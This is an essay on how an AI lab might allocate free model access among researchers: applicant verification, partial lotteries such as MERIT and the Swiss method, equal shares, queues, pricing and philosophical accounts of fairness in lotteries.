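Universities can help check who is applying and whether the work is their own. NIH does not consider applications substantially developed by AI to be applicants' original ideas, and UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires lead investigators to certify that their applications comply. UKRI plans to work with research organisations to manage demand for its busiest calls. But if universities decide which applications go forward, they may favour their established researchers,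 and independent safety researchers have no university to nominate them. For AI credits, it would be enough for an institution or a referee to confirm that the applicant is a real researcher.

UKRI will also use in-person checks, such as interviews, for higher-risk awards. If two staff members, each costing $50 an hour, interviewed five applicants for half an hour each, the interviews would cost $250, not counting the applicants' time. That is 25% of a $1,000 award and 0.5% of a $50,000 award.

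Shorter forms work best when applicants have little to gain by perfecting them. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* describes an Australian health research scheme whose applicants spent about seven days on a proposal and heard the result in six to eight weeks. Its awards were typically about AU$60,000 to AU$75,000, and the smaller prize may explain part of the time saved. Even so, the 74 eligible applicants in the first round together spent about 84 working days for each of the six awards.

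For a $1,000 credit, the lab could ask applicants only for facts that staff can check and a few sentences on the experiment, including which model it needs and how many runs. If there were many entries, staff could put them in random order and check them in turn until 100 had passed. Every qualified applicant would have the same chance as if staff had checked all the entries before the draw.

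## When a random draw beats the top score

Once reviewers have scored the applications, a lottery can no longer save the time spent writing and reading them. If the lab wants the best research, it should draw lots at that point only if a draw can do better than taking the top scores. In mathematical models and simulations, a draw can do better under some conditions.

### Why a trusted forecast leaves no use for chance

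Goldberg and colleagues support partial lotteries, but they begin with a proof that counts against using a lottery. Suppose the lab has a complete probability model, so that after seeing the reviews it knows how likely each application is to have any given quality. It can then calculate the expected value of every possible set of 100 winners. A lottery's expected value is a weighted average of the expected values of the sets it might pick, and an average can't exceed the highest number in it, so at least one fixed set has an expected value at least as high as the lottery's.

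If one set of proposals has an expected value of 60 and another 50, choosing between them by coin toss has an expected value of 55. If both have an expected value of 60, so does the coin toss. A lottery therefore never beats choosing the set with the higher expected value, even when reviewers are unreliable. Noisier scores only bring the expected values closer together, so a lottery loses less.

The proof holds whatever the lab values about the winners, including their variety. But it takes the reviews as given, so it doesn't account for how the rule might affect applicants' and reviewers' behavior. It also leaves out what the lab could learn by comparing winners with losers.

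Statisticians raised a similar objection in 1998, when Boyle proposed lotteries for selecting among people with test scores near a cutoff. As Avin recounts, they argued that if a test's errors are random, the higher scorer is still more likely to be the better candidate, so a draw would pass over the better candidate more often than the test would. Boyle replied that higher scores may stop predicting success above a certain level, that a test may be biased or miss rare abilities, and that an organisation may need a varied group more than it needs the highest scorers.

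None of these replies refutes the proof. If scores stop predicting success, a draw does no harm, but it still has no advantage. A lab that knew the size of a bias could correct the scores, and one that knew the value of variety could choose a varied group on purpose. Boyle's points are stronger when the lab doesn't know enough to assign probabilities to them.

### Guaranteeing a chance of the best

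Goldberg and colleagues doubt that funders have a model of reviewer error they can trust. Such models have performed poorly in practice, and funders usually have no record of true quality to check them against. Review scales are also arbitrary, so the step from 6 to 7 may reflect a larger or smaller difference in quality than the step from 8 to 9.

They therefore assume only that the funder can give each proposal a range of plausible quality. One proposal is clearly better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's; if the ranges overlap, either could be better. The funder wants to pick as many of the truly best proposals as possible, and it judges each selection rule by how well it would do under the least favourable ranking the ranges allow.

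Suppose there is one place and three proposals. A's quality lies between 7 and 9, B's between 5 and 8.5, and C's between 4 and 6. A is better than C, so the best proposal must be A or B. If the lab simply picks one of these two, it may miss the best, so its guaranteed chance of picking the best is zero. If it tosses a coin between them, that chance is one-half, whichever is best. No rule can guarantee more, because the chances of picking A and picking B add up to at most 1, so one of them must be one-half or less, and that proposal may be the best.

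A threshold lottery that admits every proposal whose range reaches 5 would include C. Each proposal would then have a one-third chance of winning, so the lab would sometimes choose C over A, which it knows to be better. Goldberg and colleagues rule this out by requiring that a clearly worse proposal can win only if the clearly better one wins too.

If every value within each range were equally likely, and the proposals' qualities were independent, picking A would find the better proposal about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for the coin toss. A lab should give up that advantage only if it distrusts such probabilities enough to prefer the coin toss's guaranteed 50% chance.

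That is a lot of distrust for a lab that makes 100 awards in every round. Random errors largely average out over that many awards, so the lab has little need to insure against the worst case. The guarantee is most useful against errors in the same direction, such as a shared prejudice against an unfamiliar method, because they do not average out.

### Three ways to run the draw

The simplest lottery sets a minimum standard and gives every proposal above it an equal chance. It doesn't account for differences in quality above that minimum, which is a bigger problem when the gap between the best and worst proposals in the draw is wide. If 400 applications enter a draw for 100 places, the strongest still has a 75% chance of being rejected.

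The Swiss National Science Foundation's tie-break lottery uses the scores in more detail. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes the method, which the foundation introduced in 2022, according to the Center for Reproducible Science in Zurich. The model treats each score as a mixture of the proposal's true quality, the reviewer's usual strictness and random error. It then estimates each proposal's expected rank, which is the proposal's average place given how good each proposal could plausibly be, based on the scores. The expected rank equals 1 plus the sum of each rival's probability of being better.

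In the three-proposal example, if all values in a range are again equally likely, B has a 16% chance of beating A and C has none, so A's expected rank is 1.16. B's is 1.91 and C's is 2.93. The provisional funding line then falls at the last proposal the budget could cover. The foundation publicly draws lots from a glass jar to choose among the proposals whose ranges include that line.

The same steps work with quality scores instead of ranks. If we take the middle of each range as the estimate, the funding line for one place is A's estimate, 8. The ranges of A and B both include 8, so they enter a fair draw, and C is out. But if B's range ended at 7.9 instead of 8.5, A would win outright even though the two ranges would still overlap, because the Swiss method compares each proposal with the funding line, not directly with its rivals.

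Heyard and colleagues' method also starts from a complete probability model, and the proof shows that a draw brings no gain in that case. They use the draw to choose among proposals of similar quality. Fairness may be a good reason to do so, but it does not show that the draw leads to better research.

MERIT, the method that Goldberg and colleagues propose, compares the ranges with one another. It gives each proposal *i* a chance *pᵢ* of winning one of *k* places, and sets those chances to

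maximise min<sub>σ</sub> ∑ᵢ *pᵢ* × 1[σ(*i*) ≤ *k*], where ∑ᵢ *pᵢ* = *k* and each *pᵢ* is between 0 and 1

Here σ is any ranking the ranges allow, and the bracket is 1 if proposal *i* is among the top *k* in that ranking and 0 otherwise. The sum is the number of truly top proposals the funder can expect to pick. MERIT finds the selection probabilities that make this number as large as possible under the worst ranking. For A, B and C, they are one-half, one-half and zero.

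Checking every case would be infeasible in a real competition, because the number of ways to choose 100 winners from 1,000 applicants has 140 digits. Goldberg and colleagues showed how to find the worst ranking for any set of chances by checking at most *k* + 1 cases. Their program handled more than 11,000 papers in under five minutes on a 2019 laptop.

Wherever a clearly worse proposal could win in place of a better one, the program also moves some of the worse proposal's chance to the better one, until the better one is certain to win or the worse one can't. This never weakens the guarantee. To make the draw, the lab can lay all the chances end to end along a line 100 units long, pick a random starting point in the first unit, and place marks one unit apart from there. The proposals under the marks win. The lab needs only one random number, which it could publish.

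### When an extra place hurts an applicant

MERIT can produce results that would be hard to explain to applicants. If there is a fourth proposal, D, with the same range as C, and only one place, A and B still have a one-half chance each. With two places, A is certain to be among the best two, and B, C or D could be the other. MERIT therefore gives A a place and the others a one-third chance each, so adding a second place lowers B's chance from one-half to one-third.

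The Swiss method can also lower a proposal's chances when more awards are available. When Goldberg and colleagues applied it to the foundation's 2020 reviews, going from 89 to 90 awards cut some proposals' chances from 0.75 to 0.524. They prove that no rule can always avoid such reversals and also offer the best guarantee. A modified version of MERIT avoids them, but its guarantee may be weaker.

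### How the methods performed

Goldberg and colleagues first compared the methods on simulated reviews, where they knew each proposal's true quality. MERIT, the Swiss lottery and a plain ranking by expected rank picked about the same number of the best proposals. Ranking by the raw average score did much worse because it didn't adjust for strict and lenient reviewers. In these simulations, correcting the scores mattered far more than whether the funder then drew lots.

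A real lab would probably gain less from the correction, though, because the simulated reviewers were unlike most real ones. With the settings used, a single reviewer's scores would have a reliability of 0.76, compared with 0.18 to 0.29 in the Norwegian data. Differences in strictness made up 80% of the variation between simulated reviewers of the same proposal, while the Norwegian study found that such lasting habits explained little.

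They then used real reviews from the Swiss foundation and two machine-learning conferences. The true quality of those proposals and papers is unknown, so they could compare only the share of the best that each method guaranteed. MERIT's guaranteed share was up to 0.19 higher than the Swiss method's, or 19 more of the best 100. MERIT is designed to maximise this guarantee, so the result shows how large the difference can be but isn't evidence that MERIT picks better research.

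The table shows how much each method left to chance. The Swiss data cover 353 proposals. The NeurIPS test was to choose about a tenth of 4,035 accepted papers for talks, and the ICLR test was to accept about a third of 11,520 submissions.

| Reviews and source of the ranges | Sure winners: MERIT | Sure winners: Swiss | In the draw: MERIT | In the draw: Swiss | Chance in the draw: MERIT | Chance in the draw: Swiss |
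|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss, foundation's own model | 28.3% | 28.0% | 3.4% | 3.7% | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Swiss, all possible values for missing scores | 5.4% | 5.4% | 26.9% | 26.9% | 0.75–0.94 | 0.92 |
| NeurIPS, leaving out one reviewer at a time | 3.4% | 3.4% | 16.5% | 17.9% | 0.36–0.94 | 0.34 |
| NeurIPS, probability model | 2.2% | 4.0% | 25.7% | 27.5% | 0.16–0.83 | 0.20 |
| ICLR, leaving out one reviewer at a time | 11.1% | 22.0% | 32.4% | 22.8% | 0.51–0.88 | 0.44 |

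The NeurIPS papers are the closest match to the lab's 100 places for 1,000 applicants. If the applicants had ranges like those of the papers, MERIT would give 22 to 34 places outright and fill the rest by random draw from a pool of 165 to 257 applicants.

A lottery can include many proposals and still reject only a few. In the first Swiss row, 13 proposals enter the lottery for seven places under the foundation's method, so six lose. In the second, 95 proposals compete for about 87 places, so about eight lose. A funder that reports how many proposals entered its lottery should also report how many lost.

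### Chances that rise with the score

A small change in one estimate can also change the Swiss method's results abruptly. Suppose ten proposals compete for three places. Three have an estimate of 5 and a range of 0 to 10, while the other seven have ranges of 0 to 4.5. The funding line is at 5, so the first three win outright. If one of their estimates falls to 4.5, with a range of 0 to 9, the line also falls to 4.5. Every range now reaches the line, so all ten proposals enter a draw, each with a 30% chance.

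MERIT never switches between these two extremes, but it isn't stable either. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries*, Goldberg and colleagues reported large jumps under both methods after a one-point change in a single review. Such jumps defeat the purpose of a lottery if funders use it to make tiny differences in score matter less.

Their solution is to let chances rise in a straight line with the score. According to Avin, the Victorian economist Edgeworth proposed a similar system for choosing civil servants, in which candidates near the cutoff would get lottery tickets in proportion to the probability that they belonged above it. Boyle later adapted the idea for British grammar schools, which admitted about the top quarter of children on a test. The top 5% would get in automatically, and the bottom 55% would not get in at all. In the four bands between them, repeated draws would give children chances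 of about 75%, 56%, 42% and 32%, from the highest band to the lowest.

The modern version, the Clipped Linear Lottery, calculates each proposal's chance of selection by multiplying its score by a slope and adding a constant that is the same for every proposal. Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1. The lottery sets the constant so that the chances sum to the number of places. With scores from 0 to 1, a slope of 2 and a constant of −0.6, a proposal scoring 0.4 has a chance of 0.2 and one scoring 0.7 has a chance of 0.8. A flatter slope limits how much any one reviewer can change the chances, but it also gives more places to lower-scoring proposals.

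Suppose the lab has three reviewers score each application from 1 to 10, and wants a one-point change in one review to move the applicant's chance by no more than 0.1. An applicant's chance then rises by 0.3 for each point of average score, so the lottery covers a range of average scores more than three points wide. By the formula that Goldberg and colleagues prove, the winners' average score could be up to 0.75 points lower than if the lab took the top 100. With five reviewers, the maximum loss falls to 0.45 points because each review counts for less in the average. No other rule that meets the same limit could reduce the maximum loss by more than a tenth.

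This loss is measured in review scores. The loss in research value will be smaller if the scores barely predict that value, so a lab with reliable scores has more to lose from a random draw.

The next table compares the rules for allocating one place among proposals A, B and C. Each proposal's score is the middle of its range, and the smooth lottery has a slope of 0.3 per point.

| Rule | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Guaranteed chance of the best | Expected quality if the midpoints are right |
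|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8.00 |
| Threshold lottery from 5 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6.58 |
| Swiss method or MERIT | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 7.38 |
| Smooth lottery | 69% | 31% | 0% | 31% | 7.61 |

The smooth lottery is a compromise between picking the top score and tossing a coin. It gives applicants with higher scores a better chance, which makes sense only if the size of the difference is meaningful. Adding a place never reduces anyone's chance of being selected. Goldberg and colleagues recommend the smooth lottery for funders who mainly want to limit the influence of any one review, and MERIT for those who don't trust the numerical scale.

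A random draw can pass over a clearly better proposal. If the score ranges are so narrow that none overlap, the only way to avoid this is to take the top scores, and then a tiny change in scores can reverse the result for two proposals at the funding line. A lab can either widen the ranges enough to remove this conflict, or always rank clearly better proposals higher and accept that small score changes will reverse some decisions.

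### Variety among the winners

Reviewers score proposals one at a time, but the value of a project can depend on what else the lab supports. Suppose three teams want to find a dangerous flaw in a model, and the lab has room for two. Two teams use the same method, which has a 50% chance of working for both and otherwise fails for both. The third uses an unrelated method with a 40% chance of working. The lab has a 50% chance of finding the flaw if it picks the two top-scoring teams, and a 70% chance if it picks one team with each method.

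A random draw of two teams would find the flaw 63% of the time on average. That is better than picking the top scorers but worse than deliberately choosing for variety, as the proof implies. A lottery is therefore most useful for variety when reviewers can't tell which projects are usefully different, or can tell but won't choose them.

Avin simulated competition for research funding in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*. The model is a landscape in which each square is a possible research project, its height is the project's importance, and similar projects are close together. Researchers work on a project for two to seven years, then apply for funding to move to the most important neighbouring one. They compete with newcomers who start at random places, and about one in five applicants wins.

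Reviewers in the model can judge only projects within two squares of earlier work and never fund anything further away. Avin based this distance on the experiment in which medical evaluators marked down the most novel proposals. A completed project loses all its remaining value. In the fuller version of the model, a major discovery also makes similar projects less valuable and opens a new area elsewhere.

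In a simulation of 50 years of funding, a full lottery produced more important results than peer review when there were 10,000 or more possible projects. Peer review kept sending researchers to familiar areas that earlier work had used up. A mixed rule, which gave half the grants to the best familiar projects and half by lottery to unfamiliar ones, also beat peer review. In the fuller version of the simulation, when there were many possible projects, the lottery and the mixed rule did about as well as a funder that could see the true current value of every project. That funder chose projects one round at a time rather than planning the best course over 50 years.

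The results depend on how far away reviewers can judge projects. The lottery beat peer review when that distance was two or three squares, and the mixed rule kept an advantage at four or five. Peer review protected better against worthless individual projects in the simple version of the model, but not in the fuller one.

Several of the model's assumptions favour the lottery. Simulated reviewers cannot judge unfamiliar ideas, while real reviewers can to some extent. The simulated researchers are all equally able, and newcomers bring fresh ideas from anywhere on the landscape. Avin averaged only five runs for each comparison and warns against basing policy directly on a single idealised model.

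Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, tested the assumption about newcomers in a model with 20 researchers. Part of the money goes to those with the best recent results, and the rest goes either by lottery to five of the 20 or in equal shares to all of them. When all newcomers came from other fields, the community discovered most when the funder allocated 60% to 80% of the money by results, and it made little difference whether the rest went by lottery or in equal shares.

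When newcomers came only from existing labs, the lottery lost its advantage. Researchers who kept losing dropped out, their replacements copied the survivors, and the whole community ended up working in a few areas. The community then did best when all the money was awarded based on results. Dividing the money equally kept more people working in different areas, and clearly beat the lottery when fewer than a fifth of newcomers came from outside existing labs.

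In both simulations, researchers cannot work without funding. A safety researcher who loses a draw for API credits can often continue with an open model or pay for a smaller experiment, so a lottery for credits would probably change the variety of research less than either simulation suggests. The simulations are more relevant to restricted AI models, which may have no substitute. A draw can bring in new ideas only if people from outside the established groups can enter it.

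Avin suggests a practical way to protect unfamiliar ideas. Reviewers sort proposals into known high merit, known medium merit, known low merit and unknown merit. The funder supports the high group, rejects the low group and draws lots among the proposals in the other two. The unknown category lets reviewers say when they can't judge a strange proposal, whereas on an ordinary scale they may give it a mediocre score, and it then loses to better-understood work.

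### How wide to make the ranges

The models specify how to use a range of quality, but not how wide it should be. In the Swiss data, changing only the source of the ranges raised the share of proposals in MERIT's draw from 3.4% to 26.9%. A lab that changed its method after seeing the scores could therefore choose which applicants were guaranteed access and which had to enter the draw.

Suppose three reviewers score an application 5, 7 and 9. A simple range runs from the lowest score to the highest, here 5 to 9. Adding reviewers can widen this range but never narrow it, which is strange because the lab then knows more. Leaving out each reviewer in turn and averaging the other two scores gives 8, 7 and 6, so the range is 6 to 8. This range usually narrows as reviewers are added. With only two reviewers, both methods give the same range.

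Both methods measure disagreement, which is only part of the uncertainty. If all three reviewers give a 7, the range has no width, but they may share a mistaken belief about what makes safety research useful. A vague application can also get a wide range. When places are scarce, a high upper end helps an applicant into the draw, so applicants might gain by being hard to judge. A reviewer who knows the rule could get a friend's proposal into the draw with one extreme score. The study of rejected conference papers found no sign that a lone enthusiastic reviewer identifies better work, which is a reason not to let the highest score set the range.

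For safety research, the right width for the range around each score depends on how well scores predict the work's later usefulness, which citations measure poorly. A lab could ask independent experts to judge finished projects two years later without seeing the original scores. If projects that scored 6 turned out better than projects that scored 8 almost half the time, the ranges for those scores should overlap heavily. To learn this, the lab would need to give access to some lower-scoring applicants, because it can't observe what rejected applicants would have done with it.

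Until it has such evidence, the lab can choose its method before the reviews arrive and test it with narrower and wider ranges. Applicants who win outright with every range don't need a draw. If few applicants do, the lab has little basis for a strict ranking.

MERIT also assumes all awards are the same size. That suits standard credit grants and places on a programme, but not a call for supercomputer time in which one project requests 28 times as much as another. Goldberg and colleagues suggest treating a large request as several small ones and funding part of it if only some are drawn. But applicants might then ask for more than they need, and half the computing time may be useless to a project that needs all of it.

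## Dividing, queueing and pricing, and what fairness requires

A lab can avoid both ranking applicants and drawing lots by dividing access equally, serving people in the order they apply, or charging a price.

### Equal shares

Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing and 20 qualified projects. It can give each project five units, or draw five projects at random and give each 20 units. The better choice depends on how a project's output grows with its share.

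Suppose 100 units of access are either split equally among 20 projects or given to five projects chosen by lottery, 20 units each. If a project's output grows as the square root of its share, a project with five units produces about 2.24, so equal shares produce 44.7 in total. A project with 20 units produces about 4.47, so the lottery produces 22.4. Equal shares produce twice as much because a project's first units add the most output. But if each project needs 20 units to work at all, equal shares produce nothing and the lottery produces five working projects.

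Many experiments fall between these extremes. In the middle row of the table, each project uses its first five units to test its set-up, and its output then grows as the square root of the remaining units.

| How output depends on the share | 20 projects, 5 units each | 10 projects, 10 units each | 5 projects, 20 units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the share | 44.7 | 31.6 | 22.4 |
| Five units for testing, then square root | 0 | 22.4 | 19.4 |
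| Nothing below 20 units | 0 | 0 | 5 working projects |

The lab may not know which row describes a project, but the applicant often will. So the lab could let each applicant choose between a guaranteed five units, a one-in-two chance of ten, and a one-in-four chance of 20. The lab would give out five units on average under every option. An applicant who wants to get the most research from the offer would pick the size that is also best for total research. The lab would need a small reserve, because the number of units it gave out would vary with the draws.

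### Many small awards or a few large ones

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, used the same kind of formula to study 374 Canadian biologists, chemists and ecologists. They assumed that a researcher's impact is proportional to funding to the power *b*. Dividing the same money among four times as many researchers then multiplies total impact by 4<sup>1 − *b*</sup>. For the number of papers, *b* was 0.39 among ecologists and 0.84 among chemists, so this division would multiply the number of papers by about 2.3 in ecology and 1.25 in chemistry. The highest estimate of *b* was 1.14, for citations in chemistry, and it was not clearly different from 1.

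Most other evidence also favours spreading money. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 19 studies that compared grant size with scientific performance. In 17 of them, larger grants had no clear benefit, did worse, or brought smaller gains above a certain size. That size ranged from about $250,000 per laboratory in one set of American data to $4.5 million per project in another. The review concludes that grants can be too small as well as too large.

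Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, looked for new ideas instead of citations. They tracked keywords that were rapidly becoming more common in medical papers. Researchers with larger grants used more of these keywords, but grants below 5 million yen produced the most per yen.

Both the Canadian and the Japanese figures include everything a researcher published, whatever paid for it, and this makes small grants look better than they are. Suppose a researcher would publish four papers with no grant, five with a small grant and six with a grant twice as large. Giving two such researchers a small grant each yields ten papers, and so does giving one of them the large grant, because the other still publishes four. But in the figures, the two small grants would appear to produce ten papers and the large grant only six.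 Fortin and Currie's comparison over time is less exposed to this problem. Researchers whose grants grew did not publish more on average, which suggests that extra money for people who already had some achieved little.

*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016), a study of researchers in Québec, favours smaller grants for more people, but it attributes scientific output mainly to the number of researchers at work. Unlike grants, API credits can't pay for students and assistants, so spreading them may add less to output than spreading grants does.

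The evidence on computing is similar to the evidence on money. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers from language-processing conferences. Between 2020 and 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful GPUs had 84% to 90% of the computing power each year but only 27% to 32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rise of 3.52 percentile points in a paper's citation rank. Only 39% of the papers reported their GPUs fully, and the study counted chips, not hours of use. It also did not test whether the large projects could have managed with less.

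Some projects surely could not be done with a small share. *Science policies*, a discussion of funding by evolutionary biologists, accepts only one argument for large awards, that some breakthroughs cost a great deal. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, applied similar reasoning to NAIRR at a congressional hearing in February 2024. *AI Research Advocates Seek to Democratize US Supercomputing Infrastructure* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that Clark wanted the programme to reserve part of its resources for a few "big-ticket projects" each year, chosen by a consortium, so that computing limits would not stop them. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory agreed, and said a consortium had worked well for matching urgent COVID-19 research with supercomputers.

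Reserving some credits for large projects is easier to defend than concentrating all of them there. A lab could divide most of its credits into awards just large enough for a typical test of a model's behaviour, and keep the rest for a few projects that need far more. It would have to revise the size of the smaller awards as models change. At the same hearing, a Georgia Tech official said that one researcher had used up an institute's $1,000 monthly ChatGPT budget in a day after switching from version 3.5 to version 4.

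### Canada's sliding scale

Canada's national computing competition combines division with merit review. More than 100 academics score the proposals, and technical staff check how much computing each one needs. Most winners then get part of what they asked for. The organiser, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025), bases these partial awards on the principle that all applicants should share the burden of a shortage.

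The 2025 competition received 702 applications. The table measures GPU time in units that count a faster chip as more than a slower one.

| | Requested | Awarded | Share of requests met, 2025 | Share met, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU time (reference-unit years) | 43,862 | 13,673 | 31% | 21% |
| Ordinary processor time (core-years) | 491,353 | 416,260 | 84% | 43% |

For ordinary processors, the share of a request granted depends on its review score and size. Applications that scored below 2.1 out of 5 received nothing, a low cut-off given the average score of 3.9. For GPUs, the Alliance also considers the technical case, the applicant's past GPU use, the research area and the size of the group.

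A sliding scale reduces the harm from small errors in review. Suppose two projects each ask for 100 units, and their scores earn them 40 and 30 units. If a harsh reviewer caused the difference, the second project loses ten units, whereas it would have received nothing if a cutoff had fallen between the two scores.

However, applicants who expect cuts have a reason to exaggerate. Someone who needs 100 units and expects to get 31% of any request would have to ask for about 320. The Alliance reports that most applicants ask for more GPU time than they need and then leave some unused. It attributes this to the difficulty of estimating, but deliberate exaggeration would look much the same. Checking past use helps, but it favours established users.

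Anyone with an account may use the machines without an award, at lower priority, so newcomers can build a record. Groups that need less than a set minimum can't enter the competition, which keeps down the number of proposals to review. The Alliance says many groups obtain that minimum, or more, without an award. A lab could likewise give small amounts of API use to every verified researcher and review only the large requests. It would also have exact records of each applicant's past use.

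### First come, first served

Being first in a queue is rarely a merit. In *The Equality of Lotteries*, Saunders (2008) argues that when waiting does not reflect need, the usual justification for a queue is that it works as a natural lottery. If something valuable is going to fall from the sky and nobody knows where, it is fair enough to let the nearest person keep it, but the neighbours can reasonably object if it is visibly falling towards one person's land.

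When a lab gives out free access first come, first served, the places tend to go to people who already follow the lab, because they read its announcements, know its staff or have colleagues who do. Suppose 200 of the lab's 1,000 qualified applicants hear about its 100 places on the first day, and the other 800 hear a week later. If half of the 200 sign up at once, no places remain for the 800. If the lab instead accepted entries for a month and then drew lots among all 1,000, the 800 would win 80 places on average.

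Some people also can't act quickly after they hear about an offer. A professor who runs a laboratory may be able to sign up in minutes, while a hospital researcher waits for lawyers to approve the terms. Anthropic's capped offer for scientists requires a valid payment method even for free seats, so applicants without a suitable card may have to ask a finance office for one.

A queue is harmless until places run out, and it lets people get access without waiting for a deadline. A lab that expects to have enough places can start with a queue. If it expects a rush, it can treat everyone who applies in the first few weeks as having arrived together and draw lots among them.

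### Prices and subsidies

Charging for access spares the lab from judging anyone and discourages people who barely want it. Saunders accepts that an auction can be efficient if the people who want something most are willing to pay the most for it. But a poor patient may need an organ as much as a rich one and still be outbid. Similarly, a doctoral student with a $500 budget can't outbid a company team with $20,000, however useful the student's experiment would be.

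Subsidies reduce this problem but don't remove it. With $100,000, an AI lab can give away 100 credits of $1,000 or sell 200 of them at half price. The half-price offer reaches twice as many people and deters casual applicants, but it excludes anyone who can't find $500. The lab could waive the charge for researchers without funding, though it would then have to check who qualifies. Anthropic gives away seats but bills any use beyond a seat's allowance at its standard rates, so only research groups with money can keep working when the allowance runs out.

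Saunders's objection concerns unequal wealth, so it would not apply to an auction where everyone had the same amount to spend. A lab offering several models or time slots could give each qualified researcher 100 points to bid with. The bids would show which models and times researchers valued most, regardless of their research budgets.

### Use it or lose it

Rules that take back unused access can free places for others, but weak ones are easy to satisfy. Under Anthropic's 90-day rule for scientists, a single prompt that receives an answer counts as use, so a laboratory could keep 25 seats by asking one question every three months. Declined requests don't count, which could matter to a safety researcher testing the service's limits.

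A strict expiry rule can encourage waste, because someone who will lose $400 of credits on Friday has a reason to run unimportant experiments on Thursday. Researchers also pause their work for teaching, illness and ethics approval. The lab could let people return credits early without harming their chances in later rounds, and pass the credits to the next people in the draw.

A lab can also plan for some credits to go unused. If winners spend 60% of their $1,000 on average, each award costs $600, and a lab with $100,000 could make about 165 awards. It would need money in reserve in case one group of winners spent more than usual.

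### Equal claims and equal chances

The philosopher John Broome explained the fairness of lotteries in "Fairness" (1990), which Piller sets out and defends in *Treating Broome Fairly*. Broome distinguishes claims, which are duties owed to the person who would receive a good, from other reasons for giving it to them, such as the benefit to everyone else. Claims ought to be met, but Broome treats that as a separate demand from fairness, which requires only that claims be met in proportion to their strength. People with equal claims should therefore get equal amounts, even if each of them gets nothing.

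By this standard, giving five units to each of 20 projects is perfectly fair even if every project needs 20 units to work. It is also a waste, and Broome allows the good that access would do to outweigh fairness. If the lab instead gives 20 units each to five projects, it treats the applicants unequally. Choosing the five by a draw makes this less unfair because every applicant has the same chance, but the losers still get nothing. Under Broome's theory, equal division therefore ranks above a draw whenever a smaller share is still useful.

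Stone's *Lotteries, Justice and Probability* (2009) also starts from the intuition that equally strong claims call for a fair draw. Stone argues that justice requires an efficient outcome, a fair outcome and fair treatment. Fair treatment depends on the allocator's intentions, so it can't be judged from the list of winners alone. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stone's later book, *The Luck of the Draw*, defends lotteries as a way to keep bad reasons out of a decision. A lottery keeps out good reasons too, so Stone recommends one only when excluding the bad reasons matters more than using the good ones.

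The two theories give labs somewhat different advice. In Stone's view, a lab should serve the strongest claims first and draw lots only among equals. Broome also favours a draw when claims are roughly equal. The review of Stone's book sides with Broome on one point, that a draw can be the right decision and still leave the loser with an unfair result.

### Do applicants have equal claims?

Applicants for AI access seldom have exactly equal claims. One may have a better plan, while another has no other way to reach the model. Saunders replies that selection measures how strong people's claims are, and a lottery decides between claims that selection can't separate. A lab can reasonably treat many applicants who pass a competent screening as equals, because reviewers agree so little about their applications, but that doesn't extend to applicants whose proposals are plainly weak.

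A deeper objection is that researchers may have no claim to access at all. A company that gives away credits does not owe them to any particular researcher in the way a hospital owes its patients treatment. It gives them away at least partly so that the research will benefit the public, and in Broome's terms a benefit to the public is not a claim. Even where claims exist, other people's interests can override them. Broome (1998) argues in *Kamm on fairness* that when one can save either five people or one, tossing a coin would be the fair procedure, but one should save the five anyway. Likewise, a lab that knew a project would prevent serious harm should give it a place without a draw.

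But a lab that invites applications can come to owe every applicant equal treatment under its published rules, though it does not owe anyone access. This is because people spend hours applying in the belief that it will follow those rules. The argument is stronger for a government programme, which spends the applicants' own taxes.

Public benefit also overrides fairness only when the lab can tell which project would benefit the public more. These replies support a lottery among applicants the lab can't rank, but not one among all applicants.

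Programmes that accept applications all year must also decide how to treat people who apply after a draw. *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* discusses a case in which a sailor wins a draw for a lifebuoy, and two more sailors fall into the water before anyone throws it. The philosopher Vong argues that Broome's theory would require a new draw among all three, which would cancel the first sailor's win. A lab can avoid such redraws by setting a closing date for each draw and entering latecomers in the next one.

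### Weighted lotteries

If claims differ slightly, a lottery can give people with stronger claims a better chance. Piller quotes a case from Broome's *Selecting people randomly* (1984) in which two equally needy people each deserve a 50% chance of some food. Broome finds it implausible that if one of them becomes very slightly less needy, that person should now have no chance.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that weighted lotteries give absurd results when one claim is much stronger than another. Suppose one person needs a medicine to survive and another needs it to save a little finger. If a life matters about 1,000 times as much as a finger, the second person would win a weighted lottery about once in 1,000 draws. Hooker thinks it completely fair to give the medicine to the dying person outright.

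Piller answers by comparing two kinds of unfairness. Refusing to hold a draw denies the weaker claimant a chance, while holding one risks letting the weaker claim win. When the right chances are 51% and 49%, denying the 49% chance is worse than taking that risk. At 90% and 10%, Piller would satisfy the stronger claim without a draw, because the loss of a small chance matters less than the risk of a very unfair result. A weighted lottery therefore suits only claims of similar strength.

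The weights in a weighted lottery are also hard to justify. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood argue that it is almost impossible to calculate them correctly. Piller replies that some cases are easy, as when one person has worked nine hours on a shared task and another has worked one. Review scores are harder to convert into chances, because the result depends on where the scale starts. If chances are proportional to scores, two applicants who score 8 and 6 have chances of 57% and 43% for a single place. On a scale that starts ten points higher, the same applicants would score 18 and 16, and their chances would be 53% and 47%.

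The smooth lottery sets each applicant's chance by estimated quality, but a lab could use review to set a minimum standard and then weight the draw by need. Suppose 400 applicants pass, and 300 of them have no other way to pay for access. With 100 places, an equal draw would give everyone a 25% chance, and the 300 would win 75 places on average. If the lab gave applicants in need twice the chance of the others, the 300 would each have a 28.6% chance and the others 14.3%, and the 300 would win about 86 places on average. The lab would have to check applicants' other funding, since anyone who hid it would double their chance.

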